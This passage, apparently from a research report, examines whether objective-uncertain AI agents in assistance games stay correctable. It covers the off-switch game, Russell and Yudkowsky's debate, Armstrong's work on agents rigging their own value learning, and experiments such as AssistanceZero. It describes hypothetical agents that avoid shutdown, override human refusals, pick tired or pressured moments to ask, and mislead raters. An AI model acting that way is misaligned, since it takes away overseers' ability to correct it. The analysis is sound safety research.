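| Build the town | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Divide the valley among the remaining possibilities | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shut down and leave it to the owners | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out what they want, then do it | 1 − c | 1 − c |

Without the last row, shutting down is the best choice, and the machine should welcome it. The owners don't need to be very good at developing valleys, since they only have to do better than 1/2. If the machine were considering a thousand equally likely possibilities, a guess would be worth 0.001, and the machine would defer to very clumsy people. Arbital notes an exception when the only possibilities are that people want paperclips or staples, because a universe filled half with each probably scores better than anything people would do for themselves.

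The last row changes the result. Here c is everything the machine loses by learning first, including the delay, the resources it uses and the trouble of getting round the switch. Staying on is better than shutting down if c is below 0.3. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the machine will settle on the wrong answer, staying on is worth 0.9 − c, so it is better only if c is below 0.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this possibility. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the objective. They write in their conclusion that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, after a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational human. This condition is hard to meet, because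 anyone who knows what the owners want can usually express it without pressing a switch, for instance by answering a question.

### Why the machine would resist now

The machine in the valley doesn't yet know whether the owners want farmland or a town, but it resists shutdown because it expects to find out. Its current uncertainty therefore doesn't protect the owners, even though the argument for deference relied on that uncertainty.

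An agent that expects to learn its reward function later has reason to keep its options open, like the office-supplies robot that hesitates to use up its wire. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the strength of this motive depends on how likely the agent is to learn the reward function at each step. Being switched off would leave the agent with hardly any options, so it also has reason to stay on.

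Making the machine believe that it cannot learn what people want might preserve its deference, but Arbital argues that this belief conflicts with the reason for deferring. The machine expects the owners to score 0.7 because it expects them to farm if they want farmland and build if they want a town. If they do, it can learn which they want by watching them. If the owners would instead do the same thing whatever they wanted, and this scored 0.7 in every case, watching them would teach the machine nothing. But a skilled machine could probably find a plan that scored higher in every case, so it would have no reason to step aside.

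If nothing could resolve the machine's uncertainty, it would average over the candidate objectives and behave as if it had a fixed one. Arbital uses T for the utility function that remains after all the available evidence, and V for the one people really want. If T is far from V, the machine has the same reasons to resist correction as a machine that had T from the start.

The problem then recurs in the assistant's model of the human. Suppose the designers of the office assistant discover that the woman drinks coffee out of habit, and they want to add habits to that model. The assistant has put the odds at 43 million to one in favor of her preferring coffee. It predicts that the new model would make it bring her tea, which the old model says she almost certainly doesn't want, so it calculates that the repair would make her worse off. The designers' attempt to repair the model is also evidence,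 but the assistant interprets that evidence with the old model.

Arbital wants a machine to conclude, when people try to shut it down, that even its fully updated beliefs would serve them worse than their own judgment. But the machine treats the attempt as one more observation, updates on it, and then trusts the updated beliefs. Arbital compares the belief it wants the machine to hold to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told him that whichever he chooses will be the wrong choice. Arbital suggests the comparison as a subject for research and offers no design based on it.

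### Russell's reply

Russell answered the argument on Astral Codex Ten by treating the extra option, "do nothing, keep observing", as an ordinary action in the off-switch game. If that action is guaranteed to be harmless, he asks, what is the issue? If it isn't, perhaps because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the machine cannot be sure that people would allow it. It should then announce the action and give people the chance to veto it, as in the off-switch game.

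This reply works if the human is rational and knows the consequences. The valley's owners will let the machine stay on if that is better for them, so if they veto the plan, the machine learns that shutting down is better for them and shuts down. The sixth option wins in the table only because the machine treats the run for the switch as evidence against the forest, not as a judgment on whether it should keep operating.

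But the reply has the same limits as the off-switch theorem. Suppose c is 0.05, so staying on is worth 0.25 more than shutting down as long as observing does no harm, and suppose the owners give the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time. If the harm would be 0.25, the machine skips the question whenever it puts the probability of harm below 10 per cent. If the harm would be 1, it skips the question below about 2.7 per cent. A machine that has observed people for a long time may well put the probability that low.

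Watching people closely enough to learn all their preferences is also seldom as harmless as "do nothing" suggests. Suppose the household robot opens and reads the letters in its owner's boxes to get to know her better. If none of its candidate reward functions includes privacy, reading the letters counts as harmless under all of them, and the robot has no reason to ask.

### When resisting would be right

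A defender of assistance games can accept that the machine resists but deny that this is a defect. If the true utility function is on the machine's list and its model of humans is right, the owners of the valley get 0.95 by letting it continue, compared with 0.7 on their own. Switching it off would then be a mistake, and the machine would be right to prevent it.

Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, largely agrees about this case. If designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led from the available evidence to V, they could tell the machine to improve itself as fast as it could. It would learn to be careful in the meantime, once it understood that the world is fragile and that it would do better by waiting another month. He argues that such a machine would be safe because its goals were right, not because anyone could correct it.

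People still need the switch, though, because the machine's goals might be wrong. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the valley machine's prior or human model contains a serious error that makes its final plan worth 0 to the owners. If they can't stop the machine, they can expect 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If they can stop it, and they notice the trouble in time, they can expect 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90. The switch is therefore worth 0.14 to them, but the machine assigns it no value because it assigns zero probability to an error in its own inputs. If the chance of an error were above about 26 per cent, the owners would do better with no machine than with one they couldn't stop.

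The objection predicts a disaster only if the agent's prior or its model of the human is wrong. In that case, according to the objection, uncertainty over objectives provides no further protection. Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely such an error is, and neither can settle this by analysing the off-switch game, because the prior and the human model are chosen before the game starts.

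### How long the agent goes on learning

Rohin Shah has defended assistance games against the complaint that the agent ends up with a fixed reward. He thinks people distrust fixed rewards because a designer has to put a huge amount of information into one and will leave some out, whereas an assistance agent would spend a long time collecting that information. He also doesn't think people would want a helper that always lets itself be switched off. Devoted parents, for example, don't grant an enraged toddler's wish that they were dead.

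Shah supports the claim about long learning with a calculation. A superintelligent agent might have billions of years in which to benefit people, and a thousand years is a millionth of one billion. Spending a thousand years to learn one more bit about the reward function is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the bit will double the benefit.

The calculation assumes that a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives. In an assistance game, however, the designer sets a discount factor. If the agent discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the benefit justifies waiting for less than an hour. Shah's agent is therefore patient because its designer made it so. That choice may be easy to get right, but it is another input that the agent takes as given.

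According to Yudkowsky, the agent can stop learning while it is still uncertain. It stops when it doesn't expect to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, or when that evidence isn't worth the effort of looking for it. For example, the household robot's doubt is 0.045 after the owner's first yes. Suppose it may keep asking about the papers in general before it acts, and the time and annoyance of each question count as a loss of 0.5 to the household. Even a perfect answer could only keep the robot from throwing out papers she wants, so with N boxes left the answer is worth at most 10 × 0.045 × N.

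With one box left, an answer is worth at most 0.45, so the robot stops asking immediately. With a thousand boxes, an answer can be worth about 450, so the robot may ask several more times. But it will certainly stop once its doubt is below 1 in 20,000, because even a perfect answer would then be worth less than 0.5. Five yeses in a row from the beginning reduce its doubt to about 7 in a million, which is below that threshold.

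Shah is right that high stakes make more learning worthwhile, and Yudkowsky is right that the agent stops learning while it still has doubts. But it matters more whether the robot's figure of 7 in a million is accurate. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner has confused these boxes with some junk mail and would say yes every time. After five yeses, the real probability that she wants the papers is about 0.7 per cent, roughly a thousand times the robot's figure. Asking the same question again would make the robot surer without making it any more likely to be right. An agent with a thousand years to learn would need to use them to look for this kind of mistake, and whether it thinks there is one to find depends on its model of the human.

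Shah concedes that the safety margins may be narrow. If the human model is slightly wrong, the agent may learn a slightly wrong reward function, and that might be enough for a catastrophe. He also agrees that the margins are narrower if people can't switch the agent off. But he doubts that it is easy to get a human model so wrong that the agent approves of murder, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered, and people can also tell the agent so. This is a fair point about gross errors, but it applies less to omissions, such as a model that leaves out the sentimental value of letters, where there is little evidence and nobody thinks to mention it.

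He suggests using advanced machines to develop a good human model while people can still turn the machines off. The table for the valley shows when that would be possible. A weak machine has difficulty getting around a switch or learning without help, so its c is high and it defers. As it becomes more capable, c falls toward zero. People would have to finish the human model before c fell below 0.3, and the machine might have a better estimate of its own c than they do.

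### Many rounds, mistakes and costly questions

In all these exchanges the machine acts more than once, while the off-switch game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues say the sequential case is particularly interesting to study because earlier work suggests it creates new incentives to avoid shutdown. That work includes a 2022 analysis by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, which tested three assumptions of the original game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking the human has no downside.

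They let the robot choose among several actions, or do nothing for a round without switching off. The robot can also propose a whole plan for what it will do after each possible answer. A hundred rounds can then be treated as one large round in which the robot proposes plans instead of single actions.

Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and the household robot proposes to throw out the papers. Its rational owner tells it to switch off. If the game had only one round, the robot would obey, having learned that throwing them out is bad. With 99 rounds left, it can do nothing now and propose watering the plants next. If there is an even chance that the owner would value watering at 2 a round, staying on is worth about 99 and switching off is worth 0. So the robot leaves the papers alone but ignores the order to switch off.

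Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human another answer, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". If she wants the plants watered, she says "wait". If she says "off", the robot infers that nothing else it could do would be worth anything to her, so it no longer has a reason to stay on.

The repair is fragile if the robot allows for mistakes in her orders. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that she said "off" when she should have said "wait", and that in that case the plants would be worth 198 over the remaining rounds. Staying on and asking again is then worth about 2, compared with 0 for switching off. Doing nothing carries no penalty in this model, so even a small doubt about her order is enough to keep the robot running.

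Mistakes also become more likely as plans grow longer. If a person has a 2 per cent chance of misjudging each step, she misjudges a plan of 30 steps about 45 per cent of the time. A robot that knows this gives her refusals little weight. Freedman and Gleave point out that a designer could hide the problem by telling the robot that she never errs. It would then obey, but it would also draw false conclusions whenever she approved a plan without noticing a harm in it. They prefer to have the robot ask about one small step at a time, since people judge small steps more reliably.

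That remedy makes the agent ask more questions, which takes time. Freedman and Gleave describe a home robot that would be very safe but practically useless, because it asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot with the boxes asks only when its doubt is above 0.15, instead of 0.1.

| Change to the off-switch game | What the robot does | Remedy | Drawback of the remedy |
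|---|---|---|---|
| Many rounds | Stays on after an order to switch off, and proposes something else | An extra answer, "wait" | People must never confuse "off" with "wait" |
| A human who makes mistakes | Overrides refusals of long plans | Ask about one small step at a time | Many more questions |
| Questions that cost something | Acts without asking when its doubt is small | No complete one | |

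Freedman and Gleave observe that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause, wait for more information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just refused. A robot that skips a question about a mug will still switch off when told to. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, rather than concluding that assistance games have failed, and ask researchers to work out which "near-corrigible" behaviour is good enough to prevent catastrophes.

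This is a sensible way to judge household robots, and Gleave adds that he wouldn't want a perfectly corrigible one. But the reassuring behaviour comes from robots that treat a refusal as good evidence about the refused action. Carey's robot with the sign error carried on with the action the human had tried to stop, because its list contained no explanation for her order except a mistake. Gleave has the same reservation. He describes an agent that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she has a bias against admitting her plain tastes. So near-corrigible behaviour protects against ordinary uncertainty, but it may disappear when the agent's uncertainty is badly calibrated.

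### Would the agent steer what it learns?

An agent that is still learning its values could accept every correction while influencing which corrections it gets. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examines when an agent would have an incentive to do this and lists ways it could. It might question selected people, wait until they are tired, phrase its questions ambiguously, or choose examples that lead to the generalisation it prefers. In extreme cases, it might bribe or threaten people, or take over the correction channel and supply its own answers.

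His main example is an agent that gives equal probability to two moral views, one that baking cakes is good and the other that causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which view is right.

Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, worth 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong's correction is to judge each outcome by the values that are right in that case. One cake is then worth 1 if cake is right, and three deaths are worth 3 if death is right. Asking is now worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

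The correction isn't sufficient. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", but its values remain evenly divided between cake and death until it hears them say so. If it asks now, the result is certain to be one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the result is three deaths, worth 1.5 under its still-divided values. The agent therefore prefers not to hear an answer it can already predict. If the options had been three cakes or one death, it would have wanted to ask and would have given something up to get the answer.

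Armstrong compares this with ordinary belief. A person who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of something should already be convinced today. He proposes the same rule for values, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. Write C(u) for the claim that u is the correct utility function. For every action a that the agent could take, the rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))$$

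Asking may still move the probability of "cake is right" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must regard both outcomes as equally likely, so it cannot predict which way any action will shift the probability.

Even this leaves a gap. Suppose the agent doesn't know which option is easy and which is hard, and expects a reliable source to say that the right option is the hard one. Without that information it will do whatever turns out to be easy, which is worth 1.5. With it, the agent will do the hard thing, worth 1. It therefore avoids the source, although its probability for cake would be 0.5 on average either way. Armstrong closes the gap by requiring the rule to hold conditional on every fact h, such as the fact that deaths are the easy option:

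$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

An agent that satisfies this condition and judges its actions by its future values has no reason to avoid or rig free information about what is right. Armstrong says that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong unless designers restrict the facts it covers.

An assistance game largely meets the condition, because the owner's answer is only evidence about θ. The contrast appears when the household robot can choose what time to ask. In the morning the owner answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Late at night she says yes 90 per cent of the time, whatever she wants. The robot's doubt is 0.3.

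| How the designer defines what the owner wants | Value of asking in the morning | Value of asking at night | What the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she answers | 6.6 | 9 | Night |
| θ, with her answer as evidence | 6 | 4 | Morning |

The robot in the first row scores 10 for every yes, so it tries to get as many as possible, and asking at night gives the owner an average of only 3.6. The robot in the second row gains no more from a tired yes than from one given under pressure, as long as its human model includes tiredness. Otherwise it would treat morning and night as equally good times to ask, and would believe a yes it happened to get at midnight.

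Garber and colleagues found a similar incentive even when the human and the assistant share a correct payoff. In some of their games, a human who ignores what the assistant's question reveals does worse when she has more information. An assistant that could choose what she sees might therefore gain by showing her less.

Armstrong's rule doesn't require an agent to let people switch it off. An agent that follows the rule has no reason to avoid learning, and shutdown would end its learning, so Yudkowsky's sixth option is as attractive as before. Adding a special reward for learning doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong notes that an agent with such a reward could avoid people who might contradict what it has learned, because listening to them would count as unlearning.

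Armstrong's other design gives up probabilities over utility functions. The agent pursues one utility function, u, until it receives an authorised signal to pursue another, v. The designer's rule then adds a constant to the agent's score to make up for the change. If the agent expected 10 from continuing with u and expects 4 from v, the rule adds 6. If it expects 15 from v, the rule subtracts 5. The agent expects 10 either way, so it has nothing to gain by blocking the signal or provoking it. Armstrong proves that it acts purely for u before the signal and purely for v afterwards.

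This agent accepts correction without being uncertain about anything, but it doesn't care about what it will value later. It may not maintain the mechanism that receives correction signals, and it could build helpers that lack one. It will also give up any amount of future value for a small gain now. For example, a robot that cares only about clear shelves today, and knows that its owner will tell it tomorrow to care about her letters, would burn the letters tonight to clear one more shelf.

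## Does an uncertain agent do better than one with a fixed reward in practice?

Researchers have built uncertain agents and compared them with other kinds of agents. These experiments can show that uncertainty helps when the designer's inputs are about right, which Yudkowsky does not dispute. The critics are concerned with cases where the prior or the human model is wrong, so it matters which errors the researchers deliberately introduced.

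### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function that produces good routes on her test maps. None of the maps contains lava, so she never mentions it. When lava later lies on the shortest route, a robot that takes her function literally may drive straight through it.

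Their robot treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants. This calls for a human model in which the human's action is writing a reward function:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w)\big]\Big)$$

The weights w̃ are the ones Alice wrote, and w* are the ones she really has in mind. A route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and π gives the routes the robot takes on the test maps under w̃. Alice is therefore likely to write weights that lead to routes she truly likes on those maps. The number β sets how good a designer the robot assumes she is.

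Suppose crossing a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice, and the robot starts by giving each value a probability of one third. Her test maps have no lava, so the reward function she wrote would have worked equally well on them whichever value was true, and Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. The robot does learn something from her penalty for grass, because a different penalty would have changed the routes she saw.

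Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava and a detour costs 1. A robot that takes Alice's function literally gives lava a score of 0 and drives through. An uncertain robot that maximises expected reward does the same, because −10, 0 and 10 average to 0. The uncertain robot takes the detour only if it also plans cautiously, for example by comparing the worst cases, −10 for the lava and −1 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with risk-averse planning. They note that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

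The designer also has to choose how cautious to make the agent. As Neth pointed out, agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may turn down free information, so the proof that an uncertain robot would defer to humans by leaving its off switch alone does not cover a cautious one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test map included 5 per cent lava. They counted how often each robot entered the lava.

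In the simplest version, the robot's sensors had a separate indicator for lava, which the written reward did not include. In another, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but conflicting readings of lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. In both versions, the robot that treated the written reward as evidence ran into lava less often than the robot that followed it literally.

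A harder version removed the lava indicator and gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square. The simulated designer assigned rewards of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and did not account for lava. When the designer fitted the reward directly to the raw measurements, the results were about as good as before. When the designer first used a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

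These results support Russell in that the same mistaken reward function did less harm when the robot treated it as evidence than when the robot treated it as the objective. But the mistake was in the written reward, and the prior still included reward functions that penalised lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for instance, probably none of the reward functions in its prior would fit. The researchers also assumed that designers make simple, unsystematic errors, and they left testing with real designers to later work.

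### Learning and helping at the same time

Many systems learn a reward function first and then act on it. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) showed that an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning.

The household robot shows where such a gain can come from. Suppose ten boxes of papers arrive one morning while the owner is out. The robot has its usual doubt of 0.3 about each box, and the owner errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot's learning phase ended last night, it has to act on what it already knows, so it throws out all ten boxes, which is worth 10 × 4 = 40. If it can still learn while it works, it can wash the dishes first, since every candidate reward function favours that, and ask about the boxes in the evening. The boxes are then worth 10 × 6 = 60.

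Both robots have the same prior and human model, and differ only in when they learn. If the list of candidate objectives omits sentimental value, both may throw out the letters. The comparison therefore supports assistance games over two-phase learning, but it doesn't address the objection about the prior and human model.

### An assistant for building houses

The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues is the largest test of an assistance game described in this report. It works in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with ten block types, and has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Earlier experiments used about ten possible reward functions at most.

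The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It easily learned to build a house when it knew the plan. When the plan was hidden, it learned to build almost nothing. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so a block that is right with probability p is worth

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

This is positive only when p is above one half. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong, so it mainly learns from the rewards to leave the blocks alone.

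Laidlaw and colleagues then separated predicting from acting. Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. A single neural network takes the history of the game and produces four outputs: which action to take, how well the game is going, what the human will do next, and the probability of each block type at each place in the finished house. The program uses the last two to simulate possible futures, averaging the reward over the houses it predicts are possible. During training, the network learns to predict the house by comparing its predictions with the real blueprint.

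The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 games with houses that were new to the assistant and a simulated player that imitated people:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate test, removing the part of the network that remembers earlier moves cut the assistant's share from about 25 per cent to roughly nothing. This is the study's best evidence that the assistant gains by learning about the house over time. It tests learning under uncertainty more directly than the comparison with PPO does, because PPO was trying to solve the same assistance game.

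### The comparison with ordinary training

Chatbots usually learn first to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to produce answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the first two stages in Minecraft. They trained a network that could not see the plan to predict a simulated player's moves in 10,000 games, then fine-tuned it on recordings of an experienced player acting as the assistant.

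This time the simulated player combined imitation with planning, and built more of the house alone:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers left out the third stage, RLHF. They argue that it is hard to apply here because raters would have to judge single moves. More than half of an assistant's moves are usually just walking, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They add that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF for language models. These reasons are reasonable, but without that comparison the study has not shown that an assistance game beats training from human ratings.

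None of the rival assistants pursued a fixed reward function either. Two imitated people, and the one trained with PPO played the assistance game, but badly. The fine-tuned assistant also learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, while AssistanceZero could practise against a simulated player for as long as the researchers liked. The results show that this method can produce a useful assistant, but not how much of the benefit comes from uncertainty over the goal.

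Sixteen people then built houses with real controls. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, and some said the fine-tuned assistant did not help at all.

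### Experiments with the wrong human model

People never behave exactly like a simulated player, so the study with people is some evidence that an assistant can tolerate an imperfect human model. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested this directly by training one assistant with each of eight human models, then pairing each assistant with all eight models.

The models differed a lot in realism. The table gives each model's average surprise at real people's moves when an assistant was present, using a standard measure called cross-entropy, and how much of a house it built in ten minutes:

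| Human model | Surprise (lower is better) | House built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to earn reward, with some random error | 12.2 | 99% |
| Imitation of recorded people | 2.0 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.2 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model in the first row, which approximates the Boltzmann model, built far too quickly and predicted people badly. Assistants trained with the two reward-driven models, this one and another trained with AlphaZero, did worst when paired with other players, while those trained with models that combined imitation and planning did best. In most pairings the assistant still saved the player some work without leaving more of the house unfinished.

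An assistant with a wrong model of the person it helps can also do more harm than having no assistant. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated person repeatedly chooses among options whose value she does not know at first, and a robot decides which option she gets. Across 100,000 simulated runs, a robot with the correct model of the person improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner in the study. A robot that assumed she already knew what she liked and made only random errors could leave her worse off than having no robot.

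Suppose a woman chooses green tea four times, then black tea twice, and finds she likes black much more. One assistant assumes that she has always known her taste and that she picks the wrong tea by mistake 10 per cent of the time. It calculates odds of 9⁴ to 9², or 81 to 1, that she prefers green, so it overrides her and keeps serving green tea. An assistant that allows for learning gives much more weight to her switch. If the first assistant had taken over after her four green teas, she would never have tried black tea.

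The experiments can be sorted by what the researchers made wrong, including the simulations with missing features and wrong lists of options from earlier sections:

| Experiment | What was wrong on purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaland | The written reward | The uncertain robot met lava less often than the literal one |
| Minecraft, same simulated player in training and test | Nothing | The assistant built about a quarter of the house |
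| Minecraft, different simulated player | The human model | Usually still helpful; worst after training with reward-driven players |
| Assistive bandit | The human model | Could be worse than no assistance |
| Milli and colleagues' missing features | The list of candidate preferences | Could be worse than obeying |
| Freedman and colleagues' lists of options | The human model | Usually harmless, occasionally very harmful |

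Only the last four rows bear on the objection, and their results are mixed. The agents often tolerated an error, but in some cases a wrong input made an uncertain agent do worse than a simpler one. The Minecraft experiment did not test the prior in this way, because the test houses, though new to the assistant, came from the same collection as the training houses, and the test included no other kinds of structure, such as bridges.

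### What the 2026 learning guarantees cover

The experiments tested particular assistants on particular tasks, whereas the theorems by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cover any repeated assistance game of a certain form and assume no prior. In these games, the reward in each round lies between 0 and 1, and the human's preference θ can change from round to round in a sequence fixed before the game starts.

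The bound is on a looser form of assistance regret, which counts only a fraction of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned:

$$\Big(1-\tfrac1e\Big)\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The fraction 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, so if the best pair of policies would have earned 0.9 a round, the guarantee is about 0.57 a round in the long run. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless two classes of computational problem (RP and NP) are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

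The total shortfall from this target grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average shortfall per round falls toward zero. With the general algorithms, the total shortfall grows roughly as T to the power ¾. If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, it grows roughly as the square root of T, which is close to the best possible rate.

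The bound also depends on the number of actions. If each player has ten, the general bound on the average shortfall stays above 1, the largest reward possible in a round, for about 100 million rounds, even ignoring logarithms and constants. Algorithms often do better than their bounds, but a household would not play that many rounds.

The guarantee also has strong assumptions in the places where the critics would look:

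- The assistant sees the reward after every round. In the original assistance game it never does. For the household robot, this would be like getting a correct score from the owner after each box.
- The human follows an algorithm too. In each round she works out which pair of policies a central planner would choose from her past preferences, and plays her half.
- Preferences cannot react to what happens in the game. The researchers prove that there are fundamental limits to learning if they can, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

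Removing the prior is an advance because the designer can no longer leave the true preferences out of it. But the assistant now needs an accurate reward signal and a human who behaves as the method expects, and the designer could be wrong about either.

### Uncertain rewards for language models

In RLHF, the reward model learned from human ratings stays fixed while the chatbot trains against it. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a chatbot can fool raters into approving unhelpful answers, so training rewards it for misleading them. A natural response is to keep some uncertainty about the reward, for example by training several reward models and comparing their scores.

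Suppose three reward models give a confident answer to a medical question scores of 9, 9 and 0, and all give a careful answer 5. A developer who averages the scores gets 6 for the confident answer and 5 for the careful one, so the chatbot learns to give the confident answer. But the average is one fixed reward function, like R̄, the average of the candidates in the office-supplies game. Averaging may reduce random errors in the individual models, but it gives the chatbot no reason to ask anything. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, the careful answer wins 5 to 0, for the same reason that Alice's robot took the detour.

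The chatbot could do better than either by asking the user a question that reveals which reward model is right. It would then give the confident answer two times in three and the careful one otherwise, for an average of (2 × 9 + 5)/3, or about 7.7, not counting the user's effort in replying. To learn to ask such questions, the chatbot needs training over whole conversations, because if developers score each reply separately, a question gets no credit for the better answer that follows.

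Disagreement among reward models also doesn't reveal errors they all share. If a falsehood persuaded the raters whose judgments trained all three models, all three will score it highly. The same problem arose earlier with the designer's list of candidates.

### Where would the prior go in a trained network?

Rohin Shah defends assistance games as an account of what people want from a machine, but he does not work on them. Assistance games need explicit probabilities over a very large space of reward functions, and he expects researchers to reach general AI before they have good techniques for handling those probabilities.

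Shah's other reason is that training a large network amounts to a search for a program that scores well on the training examples, and the intelligence is in the program that the search finds. To be safe in the way assistance games are meant to be, that program would itself have to stay unsure what people want and learn from their behaviour. But developers only constrain what it does on the training examples, where many different programs behave identically, and only some of those reason like an assistance agent. Shah would be much keener on the approach if general AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

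Yudkowsky made a similar point in the exchange on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines telling an AI to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. The AI would look at some snow and then make paperclips. He says nobody knows how to give a modern AI that instruction, and that an uncertain objective is the same kind of instruction. Russell replied that this holds at most for systems based purely on deep learning. He said programmers wrote explicit objectives into rule-based systems for decades, and that AlphaZero, although it uses neural networks, is an old-fashioned program that searches a tree of moves.

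AssistanceZero, built on AlphaZero's design three years later, partly supports Russell. Uncertainty over the goal is one of its trained network's four outputs, and the program used it while planning. But when planning was switched off after training and the network picked its moves directly, the assistant's share of the house hardly changed, at 27.3 per cent against 27.0. The network had learned to act well under uncertainty without planning. This is useful for getting the behaviour but less useful for guaranteeing it, because the finished assistant no longer needs to use its probabilities before it acts. Shah's question about which program the training found therefore applies to it too.

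Yudkowsky accepted part of Russell's point, that people can train powerful systems that appear to pursue simple goals in an artificial environment, as long as the conditions in use resemble those in training. He doubted that this would hold for a general intelligence, such as one that builds other AIs. He also thought the method works only when programmers can define the goal in terms of sensor readings or know the whole environment. They can train a system to make a webcam show paperclips, but they do not know how to give it a goal about the paperclips themselves.

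Minecraft's programmers know everything in its environment, including the blueprint that decides the score. Yudkowsky allows that training might also work outside such an environment if human judges could say exactly what counts as a paperclip and the system could neither fool nor smash them.

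## What beyond uncertainty would keep the agent correctable?

If every preference a household robot thinks its owner might have treats old papers as clutter, it will throw out her letters without asking, and nothing she says afterwards will show it that its list of possible preferences is incomplete. She can stop such a robot only if it has a reason to obey her that doesn't depend on what it believes about her. Carey's hard-coded shutdown rule is a crude way to provide one, and so is the test that makes a robot keep obeying when its model fits people badly. Later proposals build the protection into the robot's values.

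### The shutdown problem

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley posed the task as a puzzle for decision theorists. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates his three requirements. The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

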